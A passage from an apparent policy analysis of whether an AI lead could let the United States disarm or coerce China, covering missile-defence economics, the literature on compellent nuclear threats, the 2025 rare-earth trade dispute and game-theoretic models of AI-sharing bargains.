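An example with invented success rates shows how small the margin for error is. Suppose an American attack destroys 98 percent of China's 620 warheads, leaving about 12, and China launches them all. Suppose also that American defences have a 90 percent chance of intercepting each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of stopping all 12 is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent, which leaves about a 72 percent chance that at least one arrives.

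Cutting that risk to 10 percent would require an attack that left only one warhead instead of 12, or defences that stopped each of the 12 with a probability above 99 percent. China could raise the risk by building more weapons. If it had 1,000 warheads and the success rates stayed the same, 20 would survive, and the chance that at least one arrived would be 88 percent.

The chances of stopping each warhead might not be independent. If one type of decoy could fool every interceptor, there might be only a 10 percent risk of any warhead arriving, but in that case all 12 would arrive. The example also counts the whole arsenal, although China assigns roughly 100 of its warheads to regional missiles.

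A 90 percent interception rate is conceivable against a dozen missiles. The United States has 44 interceptors that each work about 55 percent of the time, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Firing three at each missile would stop it about 91 percent of the time if the failures were independent and China used no decoys. But 44 interceptors could not stop hundreds of missiles, so the first strike would have to destroy nearly all of China's missiles.

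### The case that AI could do it

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes one of the most detailed cases that AI could let a country disarm a nuclear-armed rival in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale argues that this is physically possible but has been too expensive. Large networks of satellites could search for submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones could follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space could stop surviving missiles. The United States is already working on early versions of several of these systems. Pimpale expects that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s.

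The argument depends on whether a missile costs more than the interceptor needed to stop it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor costs $10 million, so building missiles is the better investment. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, missile defence would be the better investment, but that would take a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction that Pimpale forecasts would only make the two prices equal.

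Even a tenfold saving is a lot to expect. Pimpale examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. If AI made all of that work free, 31 to 51 percent of their present costs would remain, so the total would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale gives some reason to think it could, because part of the production budget also pays engineers, and components are expensive partly because of the research and testing behind them. One device that helps satellites orient themselves can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. A tenfold saving would still require similar reductions all the way down the supply chain.

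Sceptics accept some of this. Winter-Levy thought AI was well suited to finding mobile launchers in satellite images and could shrink the area an attacker had to search by orders of magnitude. Winter-Levy also thought cyberattacks were the most plausible way for AI to weaken command networks, and the hardest to assess. RAND's Jim Mitre told the Senate in March 2025 that human-level AI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. But Mitre's example was a cyberattack that left the victim unable to launch its own cyberattack, which falls far short of disabling its submarines.

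### A rival that also has better AI

Whether AI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation may depend on the size of a country's lead rather than on its AI reaching a particular level, and that lead might have to be very large. China will also have better AI by 2035, so it isn't enough that the AI of 2035 might defeat the nuclear forces of 2026. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates the point with numbered levels of AI capability. A state with level 30 AI might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 without being able to dominate one at level 29.

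If China stayed eight months behind, it would design its countermeasures with AI as good as America's had been eight months earlier. AI would also make Chinese missiles cheaper. In Pimpale's example, if the price of a missile fell from $1 million to $200,000, a $1 million interceptor would again be a bad investment.

Many countermeasures don't require advanced AI. China could cover roads with netting, build decoy launchers, drive the real ones faster or play recordings of submarines underwater. It could also develop weapons that missile defences would not stop, as Russia has done with a nuclear-powered torpedo. Winter-Levy said decoys are often much cheaper than the interceptors needed to deal with them.

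Pimpale thinks the leader could still win this contest, because better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent another. That is plausible for a lead of several years but much less so for one of several months. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that a lead could grow that large, because the rival could steal the leader's models. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a widely used five-level security scale, where level five would keep out the most capable states.

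Very rapid self-improvement could put the leader far ahead before rivals could catch up by stealing or copying its AI. *Against racing to AGI* replies that such rapid improvement would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and it could not then use the AI to dominate anyone. This objection is serious but not conclusive, since the leader might keep control.

### Turning better models into weapons

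A better AI model would not be enough to stop nuclear retaliation, because the United States would also have to build satellites, drones and interceptors, train people to use them and connect them all. Pimpale estimates that this would take two to five years from the time a country gained a sufficient lead, partly because there is a limit to how fast engineers can run experiments. The low end of that range, two years, is the longest lead that Anthropic hopes for. The lead could be shorter than the construction period, because American AI would keep improving, but it would have to stay large enough throughout to defeat whatever China built in the meantime.

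The political scientist James Fearon is more sceptical in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Like Bauschard, he points out that a brilliant drone design still needs factories, and he adds that setting them up takes thousands of small decisions, often among people who disagree. The largest military benefit of AI might therefore go to whichever country used it to make its defence industry more efficient. That could favour China, given its manufacturing strength.

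Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing a missile defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even if AI cut the cost to a tenth, the system would still cost $350 billion, and one that could stop China's missiles would have to be much larger.

China could watch the satellites being launched and the interceptors entering service, which would give it time to respond, but it might not notice a sudden improvement in how American intelligence agencies analyse data they already collect. Winter-Levy considers such an improvement one way a temporary window of vulnerability could open. There is a partial precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. According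 to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Even so, Winter-Levy thinks the United States was never able to carry out a splendid first strike in those years.

The best reason to think AI might affect deterrence differently from earlier weapons technologies is speed. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that deterrence survived the invention of long-range missiles because they improved slowly enough for each side to protect its forces. If the United States had suddenly acquired a modern missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers, both sides would have been tempted to strike first. AI could produce a jump like that if it sped up manufacturing as well as research. If it sped up only research, China would probably have years to adapt.

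### Would a president trust it?

Even if the United States built a system that could disarm China, American leaders could not be sure that it would work. They could test a radar or an interceptor, but they could never rehearse the whole attack against real Chinese forces. Fearon doubts that AI could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps all had to go right. AI could improve the simulations, but nobody would know whether they were accurate until the attack began. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. A president who believed this and ordered an attack would still be risking Chinese retaliation against American cities if the system was wrong.

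Fearon reports that RAND's Edward Geist went further in a 2023 book, arguing that combining sensor data well enough to find every weapon may be beyond any possible computer, because the problem is too complex and too much information is missing. Winter-Levy was not sure about going that far. A problem that no computer can solve exactly may still have good approximate solutions, but a disarming attack leaves little room for approximation, and China could make the problem harder by adding decoys.

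Some strategists think an imperfect attack could still be useful, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. This approach, called "damage limitation", has long been US policy. In the illustrative example, an average of 1.2 Chinese warheads would arrive instead of hundreds. That might matter a great deal to a president who thought nuclear war was about to start anyway. But a president seems much less likely to accept a 72 percent chance of losing a city to cap the size of Chinese training runs.

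**Threats give up surprise.** Pimpale thinks a disarming attack would be most feasible in peacetime and without warning, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. But Washington cannot use a capability as leverage while keeping it secret. If it told China to accept limits or lose its nuclear forces, China could disperse its launchers, send submarines to sea and prepare to launch on warning. Pimpale notes that revealing the capability might make the rival give in without a war, but would also give it time to work on countermeasures. Forcing a settlement may take a larger advantage than a surprise attack would, because the capability has to work against a prepared opponent.

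### Which demands require the ability to disarm

Unless the United States made demands that China might risk nuclear war to resist, it would not need a large lead in AI models, the time to turn that lead into weapons, or the confidence to use them. Fearon and Winter-Levy agree that nuclear weapons protect a state most on matters it considers vital, such as its territory or the survival of its government. A demand that the Communist Party give up power would fall into this category. A demand that China dismantle its AI industry while American companies carried on might too, especially if Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was close.

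A temporary cap on training runs in both countries would be a much smaller demand. China would lose something by accepting it, but probably not enough to make a Chinese threat of nuclear war believable. Trade restrictions or an offer of computing power might therefore be enough to secure the cap, even without the ability to disarm China.

What a country threatens matters as well as what it demands. Even if Washington could not destroy China's nuclear forces, it could threaten to sabotage Chinese data centres, provided it was confident that China would not respond with nuclear weapons. China's official policy is never to use them first, and Kristensen and colleagues think it would take a great deal for China to break that promise. They also report that Chinese officials have privately said a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces could be an exception. By that standard, attacking a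 data centre would be less dangerous than attacking a missile base, though China could still retaliate with conventional missiles or cyberattacks.

A partial ability to disarm China could be worse for bargaining than none. China might respond by keeping more weapons ready to fire, or by letting lower-ranking officers launch them in case an attack cut those officers off from China's leaders. Winter-Levy warned that both sides would then face a greater risk of accidental nuclear war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, recommends that the United States put avoiding strategic disaster first, however AI develops.

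The prospect of such a capability might be more useful to trade away than to pursue. Pimpale considers a treaty to limit interceptors and surveillance satellites but doubts that the leading country would sign it, because only the country behind would benefit. Both would benefit if China offered limits on its own AI in return. The United States would give up weapons it might never be able to rely on, and China would get more security for its nuclear forces, which it already spends heavily to protect.

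## Does resolve or capability decide who gives way?

As long as China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, it and the United States could do each other terrible damage in a confrontation over AI. Political scientists have argued for decades about which side gives way when both face that danger. Some think the country that cares less about the dispute gives way, in which case even a long American lead in AI might not move a determined China. Others think stronger forces still help, because a country that would suffer less in a war can risk one more readily. In that case, a lead could be useful well before it allowed the United States to disarm China.

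In a 1979 article, *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that resolve decides who gives way. He reasoned that once each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, extra warheads gave neither a usable advantage, so the outcome would depend on which side was willing to bear more loss and risk. Richard Betts's *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987) examines Cold War crises in which leaders hinted at using nuclear weapons, and describes behaviour that fits neither theory neatly. American presidents were not consciously bluffing when they made these threats, but they were also unprepared for the consequences if the threats failed.

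### When a state resists

Let *Y* be what a state loses by yielding, *H* what it loses if the other side carries out its threat, and *p* the chance that this happens. The state does better by resisting as long as *Y* exceeds *p* × *H*, so it will tolerate any risk below *Y*/*H*. If it would lose 20 by yielding and 200 in a war, it will hold out until the chance of war reaches 10 percent.

The state making the demand faces the same calculation, since it would lose something by backing down and a war would hurt it too. Schelling saw that nuclear threats could therefore work even when nobody would start a nuclear war on purpose. A government can put its forces on alert or move missiles forward, and each step raises the chance of an unintended war. The crisis then becomes a contest over who will tolerate more risk, known as brinkmanship.

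Superiority could affect this contest by reducing *H*. Kroenig (2013) argued in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* that a state with the larger arsenal expects to lose less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one. Suppose both states would lose 20 by yielding, but in a war the stronger state would lose 100 and the weaker one 200. The stronger state will accept a risk of up to 20 percent and the weaker one only 10 percent, so the weaker state should give way first. But if the weaker state would lose 50 by yielding, its limit rises to 25 percent and it should win.

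Kroenig's theory therefore leaves room for resolve. He and Jervis disagree about how much less the stronger state would suffer. If its losses in a war were 190 instead of 200, its limit would rise only from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent. Debs (2026), in *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security*, points out that those who dismiss superiority do so only after assuming the nuclear balance makes no military difference. AI might weaken that assumption if it made damage limitation more effective, which would reduce the American *H*.

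### What the historical studies found

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) is the largest collection of cases. It lists 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change something material and threatened to use force if it refused. It excludes threats made during a war and threats against rebels or terrorists. The targets complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41 percent.

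Military strength did not seem to make threats more successful. States that spent more on their armed forces than their targets succeeded 36 percent of the time, while those that spent less succeeded 60 percent of the time. Nuclear-armed states threatening states without nuclear weapons succeeded in six of 33 episodes. Threats worked more often when they came with visible preparations for war. Half of those accompanied by troop mobilisations or conspicuous manoeuvres succeeded, compared with one in eight of the others.

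These simple comparisons could mislead, because strong states may get into harder disputes. *Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017) reanalysed the same threats, adjusting for conventional forces, past conflict, shows of force and whether the dispute was over territory or leadership. It counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. By that standard, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time and others 32 percent. After the adjustments, the estimated rates were 29 and 41 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The book also found no clear nuclear advantage when it compared arsenal sizes, or when it counted partial compliance and threats that led to fewer than 100 deaths as successes.

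Sechser and Fuhrmann also looked for evidence that nuclear-armed states had taken on harder cases. Only 51 percent of those states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent of other states'. Many of the failures were over things the target could have given up with little material loss. For example, North Korea, Cambodia and Iran refused American demands to release captured ships or hostages. Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that nuclear weapons are useless for seizing things, that using them would provoke a huge international backlash, and that a coercer seldom has enough at stake to accept that backlash.

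Kroenig reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, the state with more warheads was more likely to win, even after he accounted for conventional forces and for how states got into crises. He took the crises from the widely used International Crisis Behavior database. He also used its record of who won, with a few changes, and counted compromises and stalemates as not winning, the same as defeats. Kroenig found some evidence that the stakes mattered too.

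### Why the studies disagree

Sechser and Fuhrmann studied whether targets complied with the demands of nuclear-armed states, while Kroenig studied which of two nuclear-armed states came out ahead in a crisis. Kroenig's cases are closer to a dispute between Washington and Beijing because both sides have nuclear weapons. But Sechser and Fuhrmann's outcome is more relevant to forcing a settlement, since a state can come out ahead in a crisis without making its rival do anything.

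Most cases in both studies involved no nuclear threat, so they show at most how states behave when one of them has nuclear weapons. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) searched for cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use nuclear weapons, and found only ten. They counted 50 pairings of a nuclear-armed challenger and a target in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, of which only six included such a threat, as did 17 percent of Kroenig's cases.

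Even well-known crises look different from one study to the next.

| Crisis | Crisis database | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Downes and Glaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | The United States and the Soviet Union both won | The Soviet threat succeeded | The Soviet threat failed, because Britain and France very likely withdrew for other reasons |
| Congo hostages, 1964 | The United States won | Nobody threatened the Soviet Union | Not a nuclear threat |
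| Chinese–Soviet border, 1969 | Stalemate, which Kroenig changed to a Soviet victory | Two Soviet threats failed, one of which succeeded under looser rules | One Soviet threat failed and another succeeded |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995 | The United States won | Deterrence | Deterrence |

In an exchange on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Sechser and Fuhrmann noted that, according to the crisis database, the state with more warheads had won only ten of Kroenig's 20 crises, which they likened to a coin flip. That comparison is unfair to Kroenig, because eight of the crises had no winner and the state with fewer warheads won only two. Ten wins to two would be fairly impressive, but four of the ten are doubtful. Belgian troops rescued the hostages in the Congo without anyone making a demand of the Soviet Union, and the United States was deterring China in 1995. The other two are India's victories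 over Pakistan, where nobody knows for certain which country had more usable weapons. Without these four, the record is six to two over half a century.

Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, rechecked Kroenig's statistics. His analysis implied about a 0.3 percent chance of so strong a pattern if superiority made no difference. After they corrected an error in how the data grouped the crises and used a method better suited to small samples, the chance rose to about 7 percent, just above the usual 5 percent cut-off. They found that a secure second-strike capability was more consistently associated with winning than a larger arsenal was, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. If they are right, China's ability to hide its launchers matters more than the number of warheads on each side.

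Sechser's data have problems too. In the same blog exchange, Kroenig complained that almost nothing in them predicts success except a show of force, and that the other patterns suggest that weakness helps. He found this so implausible that he concluded the data must be biased in favour of weak states. His worry is reasonable, but the pattern may arise because a weak state that threatens a stronger one has probably chosen its moment carefully, while a strong state can risk threats that it half expects to fail.

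Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, suggest that nuclear crises follow several logics, so an average across crises depends heavily on which ones a researcher includes. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, instead examine what leaders said at the time in four crises that supporters of nuclear superiority often cite, including the Cuban missile crisis. They conclude that the leaders responsible found superiority irrelevant at best and dangerous at worst. Such records are good evidence of how American presidents felt about their own advantage, but less good evidence of whether Moscow would have yielded as readily to a weaker opponent.

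### When a rival has already counted the lead

Downes and Glaser's explanation for the mixed results applies directly to AI. A state usually knows roughly how strong its opponent is before a crisis begins. If it is much weaker and cares little about the issue, it concedes early or avoids the dispute, so the states that enter a crisis are those that care a great deal or are strong enough to resist. Superior strength has already had its effect by the time a crisis begins, and the outcome depends on what each side learns during the crisis about how much the other cares.

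This does not apply when the threat comes as a surprise. Japan did not know about the atomic bomb when it went to war, so it had to reconsider its position suddenly in August 1945. In such cases, Downes and Glaser expect a large advantage to help. The published version of their study, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), keeps this distinction. They count three successes among the ten threats they study: the one against Japan, the American threat over Cuba in 1962, and the second Soviet threat against China in 1969.

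Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, found that in crises between nuclear-armed states, the side with more warheads was more likely to win when the two arsenals were similar in size, but this advantage faded as the gap grew. They reason that a much weaker state will give in before a crisis starts unless giving in would threaten its existence. One that enters a crisis anyway is therefore likely to be desperate, and will accept more risk than its opponent.

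If AI leads work in the same way, a lead that grows slowly and in public should affect China's behaviour long before any ultimatum. Beijing might make small concessions early, build more missiles or look for ways to hurt the American economy. By the time Washington issued a threat, China would have decided which demands to refuse, and another six months of American progress might change little. A sudden and convincing demonstration of a new capability could have more effect, but the historical evidence for this is thin. The one clear case in which surprise succeeded involved a country that had no nuclear weapons and was already losing a war.

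### Why strong states' threats fail

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argued that yielding to a threat damages a state's reputation for standing firm, which can invite further demands. The damage is greater when the challenger is strong, because a strong state is better able to make those demands. The challenger could compensate the target by asking for less or offering something in return, but strong challengers have trouble judging how much compensation the target needs.

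Suppose Washington makes a demand that would cause China to lose 10 if it agreed. China thinks there is a 10 percent chance that agreeing will lead to a later demand that would make it lose another 40, so its expected loss from yielding is 14. If the expected punishment for refusing is 20, China should yield. Now suppose the American lead grows. The expected punishment rises to 28, but China now thinks there is a 50 percent chance of the later demand. Its expected loss from yielding is then 30, so it should refuse even though the expected punishment is larger than before.

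This argument might explain why North Korea and Iran refused demands that would have done them little material harm. It fits an AI race especially well, because the leader may be much stronger by the time it makes its next demand. Researchers have run experiments to test whether promises could calm the fear of further demands.

### What each side would care about

Two fears could make China's leaders unwilling to give way. They might think the survival of Communist Party rule was at stake, for example if they expected the United States to use superior AI to weaken the Party's control or support its opponents. They might also fear permanent subordination. A country that falls behind in steel or shipbuilding can hope to catch up, but if AI speeds up its own development, the country in second place may never be able to. The DeepSeek researcher who compared Anthropic's controlling the best AI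 to Hitler getting the bomb first expressed a version of this fear.

Either fear raises *Y* in the formula, and both probably grow with the American lead. If China would lose 200 in a conflict and 20 by yielding, it will accept up to a 10 percent risk of conflict. If its leaders think yielding would end their rule, and count that as a loss of 150, they will accept up to a 75 percent risk. Few American presidents would want to take a similar risk to secure a limit on training runs.

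American leaders could become unusually determined too. Sechser and Fuhrmann's argument that coercers have little at stake assumes the coercer wants something it has so far managed without. A government that thought Chinese AI might escape human control and kill Americans would instead be demanding protection from a new danger. Downes and Glaser think nuclear threats are more likely when a state has very large interests, cares more than its target does and lacks a conventional way to get what it wants. A frightened American government that doubted it could stop Chinese AI by sabotage might meet at least some of these conditions, which would make the dispute more dangerous than most in the historical record.

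Fear of losing control of AI strengthens Washington's resolve to get limits, but it also makes a threat to race ahead less believable, because racing would expose Americans to the danger too. If Chinese leaders share the fear, they lose less by accepting limits, and Washington may hardly need to threaten them. If they don't, they may suspect that Washington is using safety as an excuse to keep its lead. President Trump's public opposition to AI regulation must have encouraged them to doubt how much he wanted limits.

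Fear of losing first place is easier to see in American policy. It explains why Washington has kept chip controls for years despite the lost sales, and it makes the threat to continue them believable. But it also makes American leaders reluctant to accept any limit that would let China catch up. China would therefore have to judge whether the United States was determined to get an agreement or only to stay ahead.

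### How the size of the demand shifts the balance

A state's resolve depends on what is demanded of it. Suppose China expects to lose 15 units on average if it refuses a demand. It would lose 2 by reporting serious AI accidents, 10 by accepting a training cap that also bound the United States, and 60 by closing its leading laboratories while American ones carried on. It should agree to the first two and refuse the third. To get the third by threats alone, Washington would have to quadruple China's expected loss from refusing.

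Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes how a coercer wants the biggest concession it can get without a war, but makes war more likely by asking for more. A state with a large lead may be tempted to raise its demands along with its strength. If it does, what the rival would lose by yielding rises as fast as the pressure to yield, and the extra lead makes agreement no more likely.

Asking for less is only a partial remedy, because China may see a small demand as the first of several. If it thinks accepting the shared cap brings a 30 percent chance of later having to close its laboratories, its expected loss from the cap rises from 10 to 28, and it should refuse. A modest demand works best when China has some reason to believe it is the last. A limit that binds both countries provides part of that reason, since Washington could not tighten it on China without tightening it on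 itself.

A demand is also more likely to succeed if it matters more to the United States than to China. Protecting the weights of dangerous models from terrorists might be one example, because it would reassure Americans without slowing Chinese laboratories much. A demand for a general slowdown is much less likely to succeed, because both governments would think it affected their place in the world.

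### The rare-earth contest of 2025

The clearest recent contest of this kind between the United States and China was over trade and technology. It began in April 2025, when President Trump sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods. On 4 April China responded by requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets made with them. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which makers of cars, weapons and electronics need. Within days the new tariffs had reached 145 percent on Chinese goods and 125 percent on American goods.

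Both sides soon wanted relief, and in Geneva on 12 May they agreed to cut these tariffs to 30 and 10 percent for 90 days. Washington expected China to resume magnet exports, but China was slow to issue licences, and Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets. Washington accused Beijing of breaking the deal and restricted exports of chip-design software and jet-engine parts, while Beijing objected to new American warnings against using Huawei's AI chips. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up licences and the United States lifted the software restrictions. In July Washington also allowed Nvidia to resume selling China the H20, an AI chip it had blocked in April. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that decision was part of the deal over magnets.

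The second round was shorter. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, which affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls. They covered five more metals and some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material, and subjected exports used for advanced chips and for AI with military uses to special scrutiny. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. When he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, China agreed to suspend the October controls for a year. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and cut tariffs by ten percentage points.

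Both governments therefore gave way, but mostly on measures they had just introduced. The ownership rule was a month old and China's October controls were three weeks old. Washington kept its older restrictions on the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and Beijing kept the licensing system it had created in April. Unblocking the H20 was a more substantial American concession, because Washington had blocked it on national security grounds, but the chip was far from Nvidia's best.

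The episode shows that a country behind in AI can put heavy pressure on the leader if it controls something else the leader needs. A longer lead in AI models would not have supplied Ford with magnets. The episode also suggests that the United States was less willing to accept economic harm than its tariff threats implied, which is a problem for the proposal to throttle trade until China accepts AI limits.

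The tariff dispute does not show whether resolve or capability decides who gives way. China may have done well because it cared more, or because magnets are harder to replace quickly than what the United States was withholding. Nobody threatened force, so the dispute would not appear in Sechser's data, and neither side was asking the other to limit its AI. In a dispute over AI, American leaders who would not accept factory closures to win on tariffs might accept them to prevent a disaster they really feared, and China might accept far more harm to avoid permanent second place.

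The same pressure may not work again. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner, to reduce the country's dependence on China. China has been trying to replace American chips to reduce its own dependence on the United States. Washington has also tightened its chip controls since then, with the 2026 rule on overseas data centres.

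## What an offered AI benefit is worth to a rival that is catching up

New mines and chip factories weaken threats, because a country has less to fear from losing supplies it can replace. They also weaken offers. China might give up a lot for an American AI system it cannot match, but much less for one it expects to match soon.

An illustrative calculation shows how much catch-up time matters. Suppose the United States offers China access to AI that would add *b* dollars a year to the Chinese economy. If China refused, it would have equally good AI of its own after *T* years. The offer is therefore worth only what China would gain during those *T* years. With a discount rate of *r*, because later gains are worth less than immediate ones, the value is:

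*b*(1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*

With *b* at $100 billion and *r* at 5 percent, the offer is worth about $49 billion if China would otherwise catch up in six months, $190 billion if it would take two years, and $442 billion if it would take five. If China could never catch up, the same access would be worth $2 trillion.

If China would need seven to nine months to catch up, which is the current American lead, the offer is worth about $66 billion. The true figure is probably higher, since China would need longer without American chips and models to learn from. But if the two governments spent six months negotiating over a system that China could match in eight, the offer would be worth only about $17 billion by the time they signed.

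*T* also varies between offers. Chinese laboratories may be months behind in models but years behind in the chips used to train them, so chips should keep their value longer than models do.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula values a single advance, but a leader can keep making new ones. Suppose Washington shared one advance a year for ten years, each worth $100 billion a year to China and each arriving six months before China could have matched it. Together, the ten would be worth about $400 billion today, eight times as much as the first alone. A short lead can therefore make an offer valuable if the lead lasts, but the value disappears once China catches up.

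China may also have to close its own AI programme for good. If the programme brought in $20 billion a year more than it cost, closing it would lose China $400 billion. That is more than twice what access is worth if China would take two years to catch up, and the figure excludes the value of any chance that China might have overtaken the United States.

Dependence on the supplier can be worse still. Suppose China closes its laboratories in return for access and would need five years to rebuild them. The United States then cuts off access just when China would otherwise have caught up. With a catch-up time of two years, China gains $190 billion from the deal but loses about $400 billion in today's terms if it is cut off, so it should refuse if it thinks a cut-off is more than about 48 percent likely. With a catch-up time of six months, it gains only $49 billion and would lose $431 billion,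 so even a 12 percent chance of a cut-off is too high. The closer China is to catching up, the more it has to trust the United States for the deal to make sense.

If China does stop its research, however, it would still need about two years to match American AI whenever it left the deal, or longer if its engineers had moved on to other work, so continued access would keep its value. Under a narrower agreement that let Chinese laboratories keep improving their AI, the same access would be worth less every month.

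### A bargain in which the rival stops and the leader shares

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a deal of the first kind between two states. The leader starts *G* discoveries ahead of the laggard, and the game runs in periods with no fixed end.

In each period, each state chooses whether to do research, which costs 1. A state that does research has a probability *ν* of making a discovery and a probability *φ* of causing an accident or some other harm. Each accident causes each state a loss of *λ*, so one state's research imposes an expected loss of *λφ* on each. At the end of the period, the leader can give the laggard any discoveries the laggard lacks. The laggard can use these without risking an accident, because the leader has already tested them.

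Each discovery is worth *α* per period forever. If both states have it, they get *α*/2 each, and if only the leader has it, the leader gets all of *α*. Each discovery that is new to both states has a probability *θ* of being "transformative AI", the breakthrough that ends the race. Neither state knows in advance which discovery it will be. The winner then gets *τ* in every later period, and the other state loses *κ*. Both states value a payoff next period at *δ* times the same payoff now, where *δ* is below 1.

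In the bargain, the laggard stops research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap never changes. The leader keeps the final breakthrough to itself. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does research, the deal ends permanently and the race resumes.

The laggard ends up with roughly the knowledge it would have found for itself, but without paying for the research. The leader is certain to finish first, and both have fewer accidents. This helps explain how models several months old could be worth having. They would add little if China had already built its own equivalents, but China would need them if it had stopped building its own.

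### Where the two sides agree

In Stafford and Trager's example, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period (*ν*), and each new discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough (*θ*). One state's research causes each state an average accident loss of 0.25 per period (*λφ*). An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period (*α*). Winning the race adds 1 to a state's payoff (*τ*), and losing it subtracts 4 (*κ*). The discount factor *δ* is 0.95. The laggard refuses the bargain at a gap of one discovery, both states accept it at a gap of two, and the leader refuses it at three or more. If losing subtracts only 1, the leader refuses at every gap.

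The model's rules determine how much each state gains by keeping to the bargain instead of racing. The leader's gain is measured just after the leader makes a discovery, when it is most tempted to cheat.

| Gap | Laggard, *κ* = 4 | Leader, *κ* = 4 | Laggard, *κ* = 1 | Leader, *κ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.1 | +3.1 | +2.5 | −1.2 |
| 2 | +2.2 | +0.8 | +5.9 | −1.6 |
| 3 | +5.8 | −0.5 | +7.8 | −1.9 |

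The laggard refuses the bargain at a gap of one but accepts it at a gap of two because its chance of overtaking the leader is worth less at the wider gap. Sharing in the benefits of a discovery brings it 0.45 per period for ever, which is worth 8.55 today. If it does research, it has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, worth 3.42 on average, and loses 1.25 to research costs and damage from its own accidents. Research is therefore worthwhile even if it has no hope of winning. Under the bargain, it shares in a new discovery in 36 percent of periods without those losses, which leaves it 0.91 better off per period, or about 10.3 over the expected life of the deal. In return, it gives up its chance of overtaking the leader, which is worth 14.4 at a gap of one and 8.1 at a gap of two.

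The leader saves 8.55 by keeping a discovery to itself, but then it has to race. At a gap of two, it would lose about 9.4 by going back to racing, so it shares. At a gap of three, the laggard is less likely to catch up and the leader would lose only about 8.1 by racing, so it keeps the discovery.

When losing does less harm, the laggard is willing to let the leader win, but the leader no longer fears the race enough to share. High stakes can therefore make a bargain possible. They also change the gap at which the two states would agree. If *κ* were 20 and nothing else changed, they would agree only at gaps of four or five. A rival that feared permanent subordination would accept only when it was further behind.

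In the model, losing is equally bad for both states, but the leader might be able to change that. Suppose it could convince the laggard that the winner would treat it well, so that the harm from losing fell to 1 for the laggard but stayed at 4 for the leader. The laggard would then accept at a gap of one, and the bargain would work at gaps of one and two. Reassuring the laggard about what happens after the race could therefore let the leader reach a settlement with a smaller lead.

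### When a large gap helps

In this example a very large gap leads to a race, but this result depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If *α* were below about 0.33, a laggard far enough behind would lose money on research and drop out without being offered anything. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect.

When *α* is between about 0.33 and 0.5, a distant laggard would keep researching, but the leader would share discoveries to stop it. The leader would lose 0.25 per period from the laggard's accidents, more than the *α*/2 per period it loses by sharing one discovery, though it has little fear of losing the race at that distance. When *α* is above 0.5, the leader would lose more by sharing than from the accidents, so it lets a distant laggard race. *The IAEA Solution* concludes more generally that when coming first is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only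 if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

AI already brings in a lot of money, which suggests that *α* is high and that China would keep researching even if the United States had a commanding lead. But if American leaders came to fear accidents in Chinese laboratories, they would have a reason to keep sharing even with such a lead.

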